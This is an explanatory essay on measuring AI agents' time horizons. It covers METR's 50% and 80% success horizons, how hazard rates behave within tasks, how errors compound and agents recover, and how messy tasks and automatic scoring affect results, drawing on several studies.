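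In some fields, the relationship between time and success nearly disappeared. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, answered 81.7 percent of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67.4 percent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would not fall to 50 percent until videos were longer than 1,000 minutes, a figure that is almost useless as a measure of how long the model can sustain work. METR points out that video length isn't the same as human completion time, because a person can skip through a recording, so it also checked the length of the footage relevant to each question. When GPT-4o-mini answered 3,000 questions, each doubling of the relevant footage lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, and the true effect could have been zero.

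METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't add basic steps. A question usually refers to a few moments, however long the video is. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, human time predicted success very well, and METR suspects this is because the slower problems are harder in ways other than length. In both explanations, human time is a proxy for something else. It also becomes a weaker predictor as models improve. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it predicted GPT-4 Turbo's results fairly well but Gemini 2.5 Pro's only weakly.

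*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a more recent benchmark of tasks designed to have long chains of dependent steps. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the designers required the difficulty to come from interdependent work rather than from repetition or unrelated jobs joined together. In one task, the agent has to file a travel expense claim by following a guide, matching receipts in an email account to bank charges, finding employee details in an old report, and revising the claim when a new message arrives.

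Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the mid-2026 models tested, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. On jobs under 45 minutes, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 completed only 20 to 24 percent, so any 50% horizon for them on this kind of work would be shorter than 45 minutes. METR had put an earlier model, Opus 4.6, at about twelve hours on its own tasks. The benchmark is strict, since an agent must pass every check on a task and tasks average 27 checks, and newer models may do much better. Still, an agent that can complete day-long programming tasks may fail at much shorter paperwork.

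Human completion time still predicted difficulty for agents to some extent. No model completed more than 10 percent of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and those in the comparison completed none of the longer ones. The designers also sorted tasks by the partial credit that five models earned. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3 percent were hard for agents too. The mismatch was among the short tasks. Only 11.1 percent of those that take people under half an hour were easy for agents, and 44.4 percent were hard. The cut-offs between easy and hard are somewhat arbitrary, but the examples make the result easy to believe. An agent that works from screenshots struggles to close a moving pop-up, which a person does without thinking, because it clicks where the button was a few seconds earlier.

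On this benchmark, human time predicted fairly well how long agents would work, but much less well whether they would complete a short task. Agents needed 150 steps or fewer on 20.8 percent of the tasks that were short for people, and on none of the tasks that took people more than two hours. The share of tasks needing between 301 and 450 steps was 18.9 percent in the short group and 42.9 percent in the long group. The pattern was nearly reversed on METR's 2025 software tasks, where human time predicted success well, but an agent could complete a task that takes a person a working day in a few dozen actions.

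## What changes when the success rate is set at 80 percent instead of 50?

METR publishes an 80 percent horizon next to each 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizons on the original task set as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. METR reads both figures off a single curve fitted to the same runs.

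### From one success rate to another

To find the horizon at any success rate p, set S(t) equal to p in METR's curve. Then (t/h)^β equals 1/p − 1, which gives

t = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50 percent the bracket equals 1, so t is h. At 80 percent it equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h multiplied by (1/4)^(1/β). The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on β, the steepness of the curve. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is one quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is one sixteenth.

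GPT-5's 50% horizon is 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon, which gives a β of about 0.8. On the same curve, its 95% horizon would be just under four minutes and its 99% horizon about half a minute.

METR declines to report horizons at success rates as high as 99 percent. It says that measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. Broken tasks would also distort the result much more. If the scoring program for one task in a hundred fails correct work, even a perfect agent would pass only 99 percent of the tasks.

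The half-minute figure is also very sensitive to β. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted METR's runs for GPT-5 and got a β of 1.11. If the 50% horizon stays the same, this raises the 80% horizon to 39 minutes and the 99% horizon more than fourfold, to just over two minutes. The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 had been flattening its curves, which probably explains some of the difference.

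The 80% horizon has a milder version of the same problem. The alternative curves METR tried lowered recent models' 50% horizons but raised their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. Counting Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as passes nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than two hours, because the fitted curve became steeper and stayed above 80 percent up to longer task lengths.

### Have the two horizons moved apart?

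If β stays the same across models, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon. Both then double in the same number of months and form parallel lines on METR's logarithmic chart, so the 80% horizon reaches any given length a fixed time after the 50% horizon does. If the 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon, the gap is about two and a half doublings, or about ten months at four months per doubling. For the 99% horizon, on GPT-5's published curve, the delay would be nearly three years.

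METR describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. The published figures for individual models look less tidy:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 15 min | 3.7 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

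The last row uses TH1.1 and the corrected fit, and the others use TH1.0.

The argument began with Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon was twice GPT-5's but whose 80% horizon was only two minutes longer, and shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. Some commentators concluded that models were getting better at occasionally finishing long tasks without becoming more dependable. One pointed out that Claude models' success rates did not fall steadily as tasks lengthened from two to sixteen hours, and suspected that new training methods had weakened the link between a task's length and its difficulty for AI.

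The 80% horizon had more than doubled within a few months by Opus 4.6, which suggests that it had not stalled, although the change of task set makes the comparison rough. The wider ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons could also come from the fitting. With a single β shared across models, which did best in METR's comparison of curves, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes, a ratio of 5.2. A shared β forces the ratio to be the same for every model, so this fit can't show that the ratio has stayed constant.

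Errors in the human times also exaggerate the gap, because they tend to lower the 80% horizon and inflate the strongest models' 50% horizons. On balance, METR's data up to early 2026 don't establish that the gap between the two horizons widened.

Some evidence from other tests suggests that the 50 and 80 percent horizons may separate. *New Paper*, a blog post announcing a study of agent reliability, describes 500 runs of a general assistant benchmark and a simulated customer service benchmark. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions and introduced faults into the agents' tools. Over 18 months, accuracy improved substantially, but reliability improved only modestly. Their reliability measure includes how consistently an agent repeats its successes and how well it copes with faults, so it could lag even if METR's two horizons rose together.

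### What does "50 percent" average over?

An agent could pass half of a set of two-hour tasks by having an even chance on each one or by always passing half and always failing the rest, and its 50% horizon would be the same in both cases. GPT-5 was in between. It always passed about a third of its tasks, always failed about a third, and sometimes passed the rest.

Two agents with the same 50 percent average success rate can differ in how often they succeed repeatedly. An agent with an even chance on every task would pass all four of its runs on only 6 percent of tasks, while an agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest would do so on 50 percent. If an agent's results varied between runs on a third of tasks, as GPT-5's did, the figure would be about 35 percent, assuming an even chance on each of those tasks and consistent success on half of the others.

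Zhao reports an analysis by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría that applied this requirement to METR's runs. The analysis estimated how long a task takes a human when an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at it in all four of four attempts. Averaged over models, this time was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. For GPT-5, it would be about an hour.

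The measured 2.3-fold reduction in the horizon is fairly small. If runs are independent, an even chance of four successes in a row requires an 84 percent chance of success on each run. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard for the agent, and assuming a β of 0.8, the horizon would have to shrink about eightfold to reach that rate. It wouldn't shrink at all if the runs at each task either all succeeded or all failed. The small reduction fits Nguyen and Fithian's finding that an agent's repeated runs at a task usually all end the same way.

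Agents may be less consistent elsewhere. Researchers at Princeton University found that every model they tested solved substantially more tasks at least once than it solved every time. They also found that agents' stated confidence had come to match their average success rate better, but that agents had not become better at predicting which tasks they would solve. Someone deciding which two-hour jobs to give GPT-5 needs to know which ones it will solve.

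### How differences between tasks move the 80% horizon

Suppose an agent has an 80 percent chance (odds of 4 to 1) of completing a task of average difficulty for its length. Suppose also that half of the other tasks of that length are easier, with odds sixteen times better, and half are harder, with odds sixteen times worse. The agent passes 98 percent of the easier tasks and 20 percent of the harder ones, which averages to 59 percent. The average falls below 80 percent because an easier task can raise the agent's chance by at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can lower it by up to 80. If the agent's chance on the task of average difficulty were 50 percent, the gains and losses would cancel and the average would also be 50 percent.

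Moss builds on this point in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He fitted a model in which tasks that take humans the same time can differ in difficulty, and used it to calculate two 80% horizons. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is for a randomly chosen task of that length, which is closer to what a user faces. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal horizon was less than one minute. METR's published 80% horizon for the model was 15 minutes.

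Moss took METR's figure to be a typical horizon and concluded that it overstated what models could do at 80 percent success about tenfold. In the comments, Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to measuring a marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so unusually hard and unusually easy tasks already affect the slope. Moss conceded that METR's figure isn't a typical horizon but did not accept that it is a marginal one.

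Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected Moss's marginal horizons were so short because many of the human times are researchers' estimates, and Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty. Moss's reasoning about averages is sound, but the tenfold overstatement doesn't follow from it. The exchange also shows how uncertain the 80% horizon is. For a model that was probably Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, while Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and his marginal horizon was about five. Kwa said the 80% figure had begun as an afterthought.

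*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) lets the steepness of the curve vary between tasks instead of between models. In its fit, each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26. If the average task has a steepness of 1, moving from 50 to 80 percent success would shorten the horizon about threefold. For tasks half as steep, it would shorten the horizon almost tenfold. An agent's 80 percent horizon therefore depends on the kind of task. But Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if the model passed at least half of its runs, so four passes out of eight count the same as eight out of eight. This discards much of the evidence about consistency.

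### Which success rate matters for which purpose?

The 50% horizon is better for tracking progress because it depends less on the shape of the curve, at least while the task set contains enough long tasks. It is also informative when failures do little harm and are easy to spot. For example, a mathematician with a program that checks proofs loses little if half of an agent's attempts fail.

Lower success rates matter too, because someone trying to break into a computer system may be able to make many attempts and need only one success. GPT-5's published curve implies a 10% horizon of about 34 hours, but this is longer than any task METR had used, so the estimate is not very reliable.

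Work that nobody checks needs a much higher success rate. Epoch AI, a research group, says many short tasks remain unautomated partly because the level of reliability required has a strong effect. Kwa gave the example of a job worth automating only at 98 percent success. At that rate, GPT-5's time horizon is a little over one minute on its published curve.

### A project of twenty stages

Suppose a project takes a person three working weeks and consists of 20 stages of about six hours each, all of which must succeed. An agent with a 50% horizon of forty hours, roughly the figure in news reports about GPT-6 Astra, would have an 80% horizon between four and eleven hours if the ratios in the table above still hold. Its chance of completing a six-hour stage would then be around 80%.

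If a project has 20 independent stages and a model has an 80 percent chance of completing each one, its chance of finishing the project is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent. To have an even chance of finishing, it would need a 96.6 percent success rate at every stage.

Retries can change this completely. The table below assumes the agent gets up to three attempts at each stage and always recognises a failure. In the third column, every attempt has the same independent chance of success. In the last column, the agent either always or never passes a given stage.

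| Success rate per stage | One attempt | Three attempts, independent chances | Three attempts, same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in a million | 7% | 1 in a million |
| 80% | 1% | 85% | 1% |
| 95% | 36% | 99.8% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% | 82% |

If attempts were independent and unlimited, the agent would eventually finish even at 50 percent per stage. The lower success rate would only raise the average number of attempts it needs, from 25 at 80 percent to 40.

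Real agents fall between the last two columns. If every stage resembled a task near GPT-5's horizon, a third of the stages would be impossible for the agent however often it tried, and the chance of 20 stages all being possible would be about 3 in 10,000. Shorter stages help if they are rarely impossible, but to have even a 50 percent chance of finishing all 20, the agent needs each stage to have less than about a 3.5 percent chance of being impossible.

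The stages of a real project also tend to be related. If all 20 are close variants of one job, an agent that can do one can probably do the rest, so its chance of finishing is much closer to its success rate on a single stage. A long task may also give the agent chances to repair earlier mistakes. With a β of 0.8, an agent with a forty-hour horizon passes about 92 percent of two-hour tasks. If the results were independent, it would pass twenty of those in a row only 18 percent of the time, yet by definition it has a 50 percent chance on a forty-hour task. METR's long tasks therefore don't behave like chains of independent short ones, though this alone doesn't show whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on.

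Retries also depend on the agent noticing its failures. Suppose each attempt at a stage has an independent 80 percent chance of success, but the agent's check misses one failure in ten. Even with unlimited retries, the chance that all 20 stages are correct falls to 61 percent. A missed failure is worse than a detected one because later stages build on it.

In a small experiment by Zhao, an open model, Qwen3-8B, had to carry out 48 arithmetic steps, each using the previous answer. When Zhao supplied the correct answer after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to its level on a short task. The task was artificial, and a real project rarely comes with a known correct answer halfway through. But a person who checks the work at that point, or a reliable test, could have a similar effect.

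In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to "fully and reliably" automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. Repeating a stage doesn't help much when the agent is using the wrong measure, because it will accept bad work as finished.

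A 50% horizon of forty hours is good evidence that an agent can complete some well-specified, week-long tasks. An 80% horizon roughly indicates how large a task of this kind one can delegate when one failure in five is acceptable. Neither gives the chance that an agent will complete three weeks of unattended work. In the example, with an 80 percent success rate per stage, that chance ranges from 1 to 85 percent, depending on whether a second or third attempt can succeed where the first failed. It reaches 85 percent only if the agent recognises every failure.

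## Do agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on?

An agent that gradually loses track of its work should become more likely to fail as a task goes on, while one that has understood the code and found an approach that works should become less likely to fail. This difference shows up in the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If the hazard rate is 10 percent an hour, ten of every hundred runs that haven't failed by the start of an hour will fail before it ends.

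Whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task is therefore evidence about how well agents stay on course and recover from errors. Researchers have used METR's data to argue that the rate is constant, that it falls and, more cautiously, that it rises.

### The half-life model

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then declines with task length in the way a radioactive sample decays:

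S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 71 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks, 25 percent of four-hour tasks and 6 percent of eight-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing a day's work has only a one in four chance of finishing two days' work.

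The model has one adjustable number, compared with two in METR's curve. Ord judged that the model fitted METR's early results about as well as the curve did, though he did no formal test. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter.

Ord suggested that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any of them fails the whole task. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. A constant hazard rate would also mean that an agent that has completed the equivalent of seven hours of human work on an eight-hour task is as likely to fail in the last hour as it was in the first.

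People seemed to do better than the model predicts. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would give them about a 6 percent success rate at twelve hours. Their actual rate was above 20 percent. Perhaps people are better at repairing failed subtasks, but Ord also suggested that the result could come from differences in the testers' ability. The average success rate of a group of strong and weak testers falls more slowly than a constant hazard rate would predict, even if each person's hazard rate is constant.

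### Fits with a falling hazard rate

Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, the usual next step up from a constant hazard rate. With h again standing for the 50% horizon, it can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard rate is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The table compares three workers who all have a 50% horizon of two hours.

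| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 32 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

Hamilton's estimate of κ was below 1 for every AI model, with most around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. These estimates suggest that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, though the decline is less steep than it is for people. They persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026. He also pointed out that κ had hardly changed as models improved. Instead, the hazard rate had shrunk by the same proportion at every point in the task.

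Ord remained unsure about some of this. A lower, more human κ would have explained the wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons, but its estimated κ was similar to that of other models, and he couldn't explain why. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as METR's.

### Why a curve across tasks can't settle the question

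Zhao pointed out a more basic problem with these fits. METR's curve compares one-hour tasks with different, eight-hour tasks instead of following agents hour by hour through the same task.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent has a 10 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance in each hour of a hard one. These chances never change as a task goes on.

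| Task length | Easy tasks passed | Hard tasks passed | All tasks passed | Apparent hazard rate in the final hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The agent fails nearly all of the long, hard tasks, so the remaining successes come almost entirely from easy ones. At eight hours, easy tasks account for 99 percent of them. On their own, the last two columns therefore misleadingly suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

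Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and METR's tasks do differ in this way, since an agent's repeated runs at the same task usually all pass or all fail. Zhao proved that whenever an agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, METR's curve could come entirely from tasks with constant hazard rates, but it could also come from tasks in which the hazard rate rises. In Zhao's model, where tasks differ in risk but share the same pattern of risk over time, a fitted κ of 0.6 means only that the value within each task is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and varying difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, which is lower than the estimates for most AI models.

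Hamilton's results therefore don't show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Agents might, but the same curve could come from agents that become steadily more likely to fail.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent more than once on each task gives some of the missing information. In the example above, suppose the agent attempts every two-hour task twice. Both attempts succeed on 66 percent of the easy tasks and 6 percent of the hard ones, which averages to 36 percent, the same as its success rate in single attempts at four-hour tasks. With constant hazard rates, two attempts at a two-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a four-hour task, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

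If the hazard rate fell during each task, an agent that got through the first two hours of a four-hour task would be less likely to fail in the next two. It would then be more likely to succeed in one attempt at a four-hour task than in both of two attempts at a two-hour task. If the hazard rate rose, it would be less likely to.

In METR's data, this comparison points towards a rising hazard rate. Merlet Echavarría found that requiring success in all four of four attempts shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, whereas a constant hazard rate would have shortened it by a factor of four. Zhao's main analyses of METR's runs found no clear case of a falling hazard rate. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the basic analysis favoured a rising rate in all five cases on TH1.0 and in nine of ten on TH1.1.

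But the result is fragile. When Zhao kept only the TH1.1 tasks that METR had timed people on, none of the ten models showed a clear rise. The method also requires an agent's runs at the same task to be independent. Runs launched together might all fail because of the same broken server, which would make a hazard rate seem to rise when it doesn't. Comparing runs from different batches reduces this problem. Only five of the ten TH1.1 models had enough runs for that comparison, and three of those five still showed a rise.

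Even independent runs aren't enough, because the comparison assumes that the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as a two-hour task. But a four-hour task may come with more code and longer instructions, and so be harder from the start. The agent would then do worse on it without becoming more likely to fail as the task went on.

Final results alone generally can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao proved that if the results are compatible with the assumption, no analysis of them can show that it is false. Testing the assumption requires recording whether the agent was still on track at a fixed point partway through the task.

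### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption in four experiments, preregistering the main predictions and analyses. Each experiment used arithmetic chains, in which the model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, the model multiplied the current value by the next number in one list, then added the next number in the other. The 24-step version of each chain was the first half of the 48-step version, so Zhao could compare performance on identical steps.

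In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87 percent) when the task ended there, but in only 573 (72 percent) when the task continued to step 48. In two more experiments with new chains, accuracy dropped by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. The fourth experiment used longer chains because OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b made almost no early mistakes on the shorter ones. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower when the chain had 96 steps.

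The longer version differed mainly in giving the model longer lists and asking for more answers. To separate these effects, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 answers. The longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and asking for all 48 answers lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. The total drop in this experiment was only 9.5 points because the sentence telling the model to stop at 24 seems to have helped slightly. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more answers had a clear effect of about 11 points.

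The longer lists added only 144 tokens to Qwen3-8B's instructions. They also led it to write about 40 percent more, so the model may have had trouble either finding the right number in a longer list or keeping a longer calculation in order. Zhao's design doesn't separate these two explanations. But for this model at least, most of the harm came from having more material to handle, and little came from the task being longer.

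The hazard rate also rose within the longer chains. If it had been constant or falling, many more of the runs that were correct halfway should have been correct at the end. For Qwen3-8B, the share correct at step 48 was 50 to 63 percentage points below the minimum possible with a constant or falling rate. For gpt-oss-20b at step 96, it was 13 points below that minimum.

These were arithmetic exercises without tools or feedback, so we can't apply the size of the effects to METR's tasks. But they show that the assumption can fail in a way that makes an analysis of final results overstate how much the hazard rate rises.

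A single hazard rate can also hide differences between kinds of failure. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps without reasoning first. At each step, the model had to update a count, process the current record and recognise any record it had already seen. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Its errors in processing records changed little, but its failure rate at recognising repeats rose from about 0.2 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second. It was no worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors involved records from 150 or 300 steps earlier and new records that it mistook for old ones.

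### Errors that lead to more errors

A constant hazard rate per step has a useful consequence, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while one that is 99.9 percent accurate has an even chance of completing about 693. The improvement looks small in a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task ten times longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the same contrast with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and sees less and less difference between models, since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. The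 other cares about the longest task an agent can complete and keeps seeing gains.

A time horizon could therefore double repeatedly even if models made only slightly fewer mistakes per step and got no better at noticing or repairing them.

In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy per step fell as the task went on rather than staying constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The models were given all the knowledge and the plan, so they only had to carry it out. Nearly all of them were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake when it answered without reasoning.

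The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To find out which, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text may treat its earlier mistakes as a pattern to continue. Larger models were less affected by length, but they still showed self-conditioning.

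Reasoning before each answer did remove the effect of earlier errors, at least for the Qwen3 models tested. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The largest models without it could not reliably add more than six numbers, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 432.

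But Zhao's two models also reasoned first, and they still did worse on the same steps inside a longer task. Reasoning seems to protect a model from copying its old mistakes, but not from doing worse when it has more material to handle. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that long, irrelevant input also made models reason more briefly and check their work less often. Telling them to check everything again narrowed the gap in accuracy. Shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain Zhao's results, since those models wrote more.

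Mistakes also cluster in realistic work. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents doing software engineering got a step wrong 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong step and 3.0 percent of the time after a right one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 58.1 and 5.3 percent. As with Hamilton's curves, differences in task difficulty could explain this pattern. Hard tasks produce many errors and easy tasks produce few, so errors would cluster even if none of them caused another. Sinha and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they inserted the errors themselves.

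Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write programs that simulate three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's scores on one set of tasks fell to about a fifth of their starting level by 13 stages. Claude Fable 5.1 declined similarly when it ran in Anthropic's programming agent, and dropped sharply at around five stages without it. GPT-6 Astra declined least when it ran in OpenAI's own programming agent, so some of the decline depends on the scaffold. These comparisons are again between different tasks, and the longer scenes may simply be harder.

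### How well do agents recover?

Estimates of how often agents recover from errors differ widely, partly because researchers start counting at different points. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined errors in agents' runs whether or not the run later failed. Agents recovered without help from 54.8 percent of errors on computer tasks (659 of 1,202) and 32.8 percent on web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps.

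*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) put agents back into the middle of runs they had already failed and let them continue. Kimi K3, a strong open model, completed 66.9 percent of tasks from a clean start but recovered from fewer than 15 percent of its own failed states. We should expect a lower figure, because this method leaves out every error the agent fixed the first time. The remaining errors were mostly wrong decisions or mistaken beliefs about the state of the work, and nothing on the screen showed that anything was wrong.

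The two results are consistent if agents fix visible errors quickly and miss silent ones. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually got past explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but neglected preparations and final steps when no error message prompted them. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, but none of the responses fixed the underlying mistake. In most of the runs, the mistake was in a plan or policy, so restoring an earlier state would only have led the agent to repeat it.

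Keeping the context short can help. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, though this worked because the task needed only the latest total. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) proposes a more general version, in which the model regularly replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues from that. But a mistake in the summary can carry into everything that follows. When Serval secretly added ten to the count in the ledger experiment, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When the model was given a correct reminder before each message, it returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

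Asking a model to check itself is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every turn. Some improved at first but later did worse because the checking used up the space available for the conversation. Others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Training can improve recovery, at least from obvious errors. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a model in 191 situations where a tool call had just failed. The model corrected the call on its next action 27.2 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and 41.4 percent afterwards.

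But a model can also become more successful without getting better at recovery. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that the length of the task chain a model could complete was only partly correlated with how well it recovered from errors. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well and completed only moderately long chains. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, further training on successful runs raised one model's success rate from 9.2 to 13.8 percent, while its recovery rate stayed at 0.35 percent. A time horizon depends only on whether the agent finishes the task, so it would rise whether a model got better at avoiding failure, as this one did, or at recovering from it.

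## How much depends on tidy tasks and automatic scoring?

METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions, and a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. Most jobs have neither. If agents do much worse without them, a forty-hour horizon represents less than forty hours of ordinary work. If agents also improve more slowly without them, rising horizons overstate how fast AI is getting better at ordinary work. There is strong evidence that agents do worse, but only weak evidence that they improve more slowly.

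### How METR scores messiness

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make real work harder than a typical test task. They fall roughly into six groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Unclear goal | The instructions don't fully explain the scoring; a program alone can't do the scoring; the result has to work in cases the instructions don't mention |
| Poor feedback | The worker gets no ready-made way to check the result, can't easily tell what difference an action made, and has to go looking for information |
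| Costly mistakes | Some mistakes are permanent; starting again is difficult; a resource is limited |
| Changing surroundings | The environment changes on its own; the work needs coordination in real time; poor choices get exploited |
| Demands on the worker | The worker has to modify itself or improve its own abilities |
| Origin | The task comes from real life; the situation is new |

The messiness score counts how many of 16 features a task has. METR's eight-hour trading program task gets no points for several of them, because software scores the result, the instructions give a target speed, and nothing changes while the agent works. Trading with real money would add at least four points, because prices move, funds are limited, nobody can reverse a losing trade, and other traders profit from bad ones.

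Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in this way and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. Judging from failed runs, part of the reason seems to be that agents struggled when they had no clear feedback or had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

The researchers then split the tasks into messier and tidier halves. Success rates rose at a similar pace in both, with no sign of levelling off in the messier half. This suggests that improvement on messy tasks comes later but does not stop.

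But even the messier half was tidy compared with ordinary work. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program scored every task, so none could get the point for needing more than automatic scoring. The trend across these tasks may not continue for tasks that score well above 8.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

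To see what automatic scoring misses, METR had people review an agent's work on 18 real programming jobs, as well as running tests on it (*Research Update*, 2025). The jobs came from two large open-source projects and had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each. One job was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji in two. The agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a simple scaffold, could not see the original programmer's tests.

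Its code passed those tests in 38 percent of runs, plus or minus 19 points. METR then reviewed one run from each of 15 jobs by hand and found that none had produced code the project could use without substantial further work.

| Problem | Share of 11 runs that failed the tests | Share of 4 runs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
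| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

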